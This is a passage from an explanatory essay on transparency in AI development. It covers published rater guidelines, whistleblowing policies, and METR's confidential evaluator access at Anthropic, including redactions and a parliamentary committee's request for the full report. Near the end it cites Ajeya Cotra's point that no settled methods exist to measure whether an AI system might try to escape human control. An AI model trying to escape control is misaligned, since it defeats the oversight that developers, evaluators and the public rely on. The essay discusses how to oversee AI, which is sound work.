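A developer that changes its guidelines as often as Apple might find it impractical to publish each version on the day it takes effect. It could instead release dated versions every three months, which would be soon enough for most research.

Publishing guidelines might also change what companies write in them. A developer that expects journalists to read its guidelines could make them blander and settle awkward cases elsewhere, for example in a chat room like the one OpenAI's researchers shared with InstructGPT's raters. Published guidelines would therefore be more useful if raters were free to say whether the guidelines matched the instructions they received in practice.

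A company gives up less by publishing its whistleblowing policy. Employees can then read the policy without asking for a copy, which might alert a manager, and outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its promises. OpenAI put its policy on raising concerns on its website in October 2024. Anthropic's promise about safety criticism is also published, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas Google's assurances about the DeepMind clause came from an executive and a spokesperson.

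Even a good policy can't rule out quiet retaliation, such as a denied promotion. A policy about reporting wrongdoing also would not specify which information an evaluator's contact, such as Tomek Korbak, may share.

### Evaluators under their own confidentiality terms

The remaining proposal keeps most secrets confidential but lets a few trusted outsiders see them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company wrote that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

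For this to work, the evaluator must be able to keep secrets and be willing to displease the company. METR uses mock questioning to train new staff to decline to answer. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier developers' employees, though it acknowledges using a significant amount of free access to the companies' models.

The first big test under the new arrangement came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research.

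Under the terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

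METR's right to disclose the redactions was valuable because readers might otherwise have taken the published evidence for the whole case. METR could also disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

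Readers still can't check the reasoning, which matters more than usual here. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together, so other experts might well reach a different answer from the same material. A trustworthy summary might have been enough if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion.

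Earlier redactions had mattered less. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the cuts, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, and said that none had affected the conclusions or the tone. He thought a company's review was reasonable for a public report that wasn't meant as "a robust formal oversight artifact". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment dealt with how Anthropic does its research, which is much closer to its trade secrets.

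Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November and requested the full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

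Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but wrote that Anthropic could still give it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument has merit because a parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, but Anthropic could reply that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians and their staff have less practice than METR at keeping technical secrets. Anthropic could partly address that risk by letting a few members read the report in a closed room. It could also put an expiry date on each redaction, since a research method that would help competitors now may be common knowledge in two years.

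In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a deeper objection to relying on evaluators. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks evaluators have a valuable role but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can sign a short opinion because accountants have agreed what a correct set of accounts looks like. AI evaluators have no such agreement, and researchers will find it harder to reach one if much of the evidence stays private.

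Evaluators could also examine how developers use raters, though METR's November assessment was about the speed of research. With employee-like access, they could read the guidelines, trace whether the ratings went into a released model, and see how the developer settled disagreements. They would not learn from the developer's files that a rater was choosing answers at random or having a chatbot do the work. To find that out, they would have to talk to raters, and the developer would first have to get its vendors to release those raters from their NDAs.
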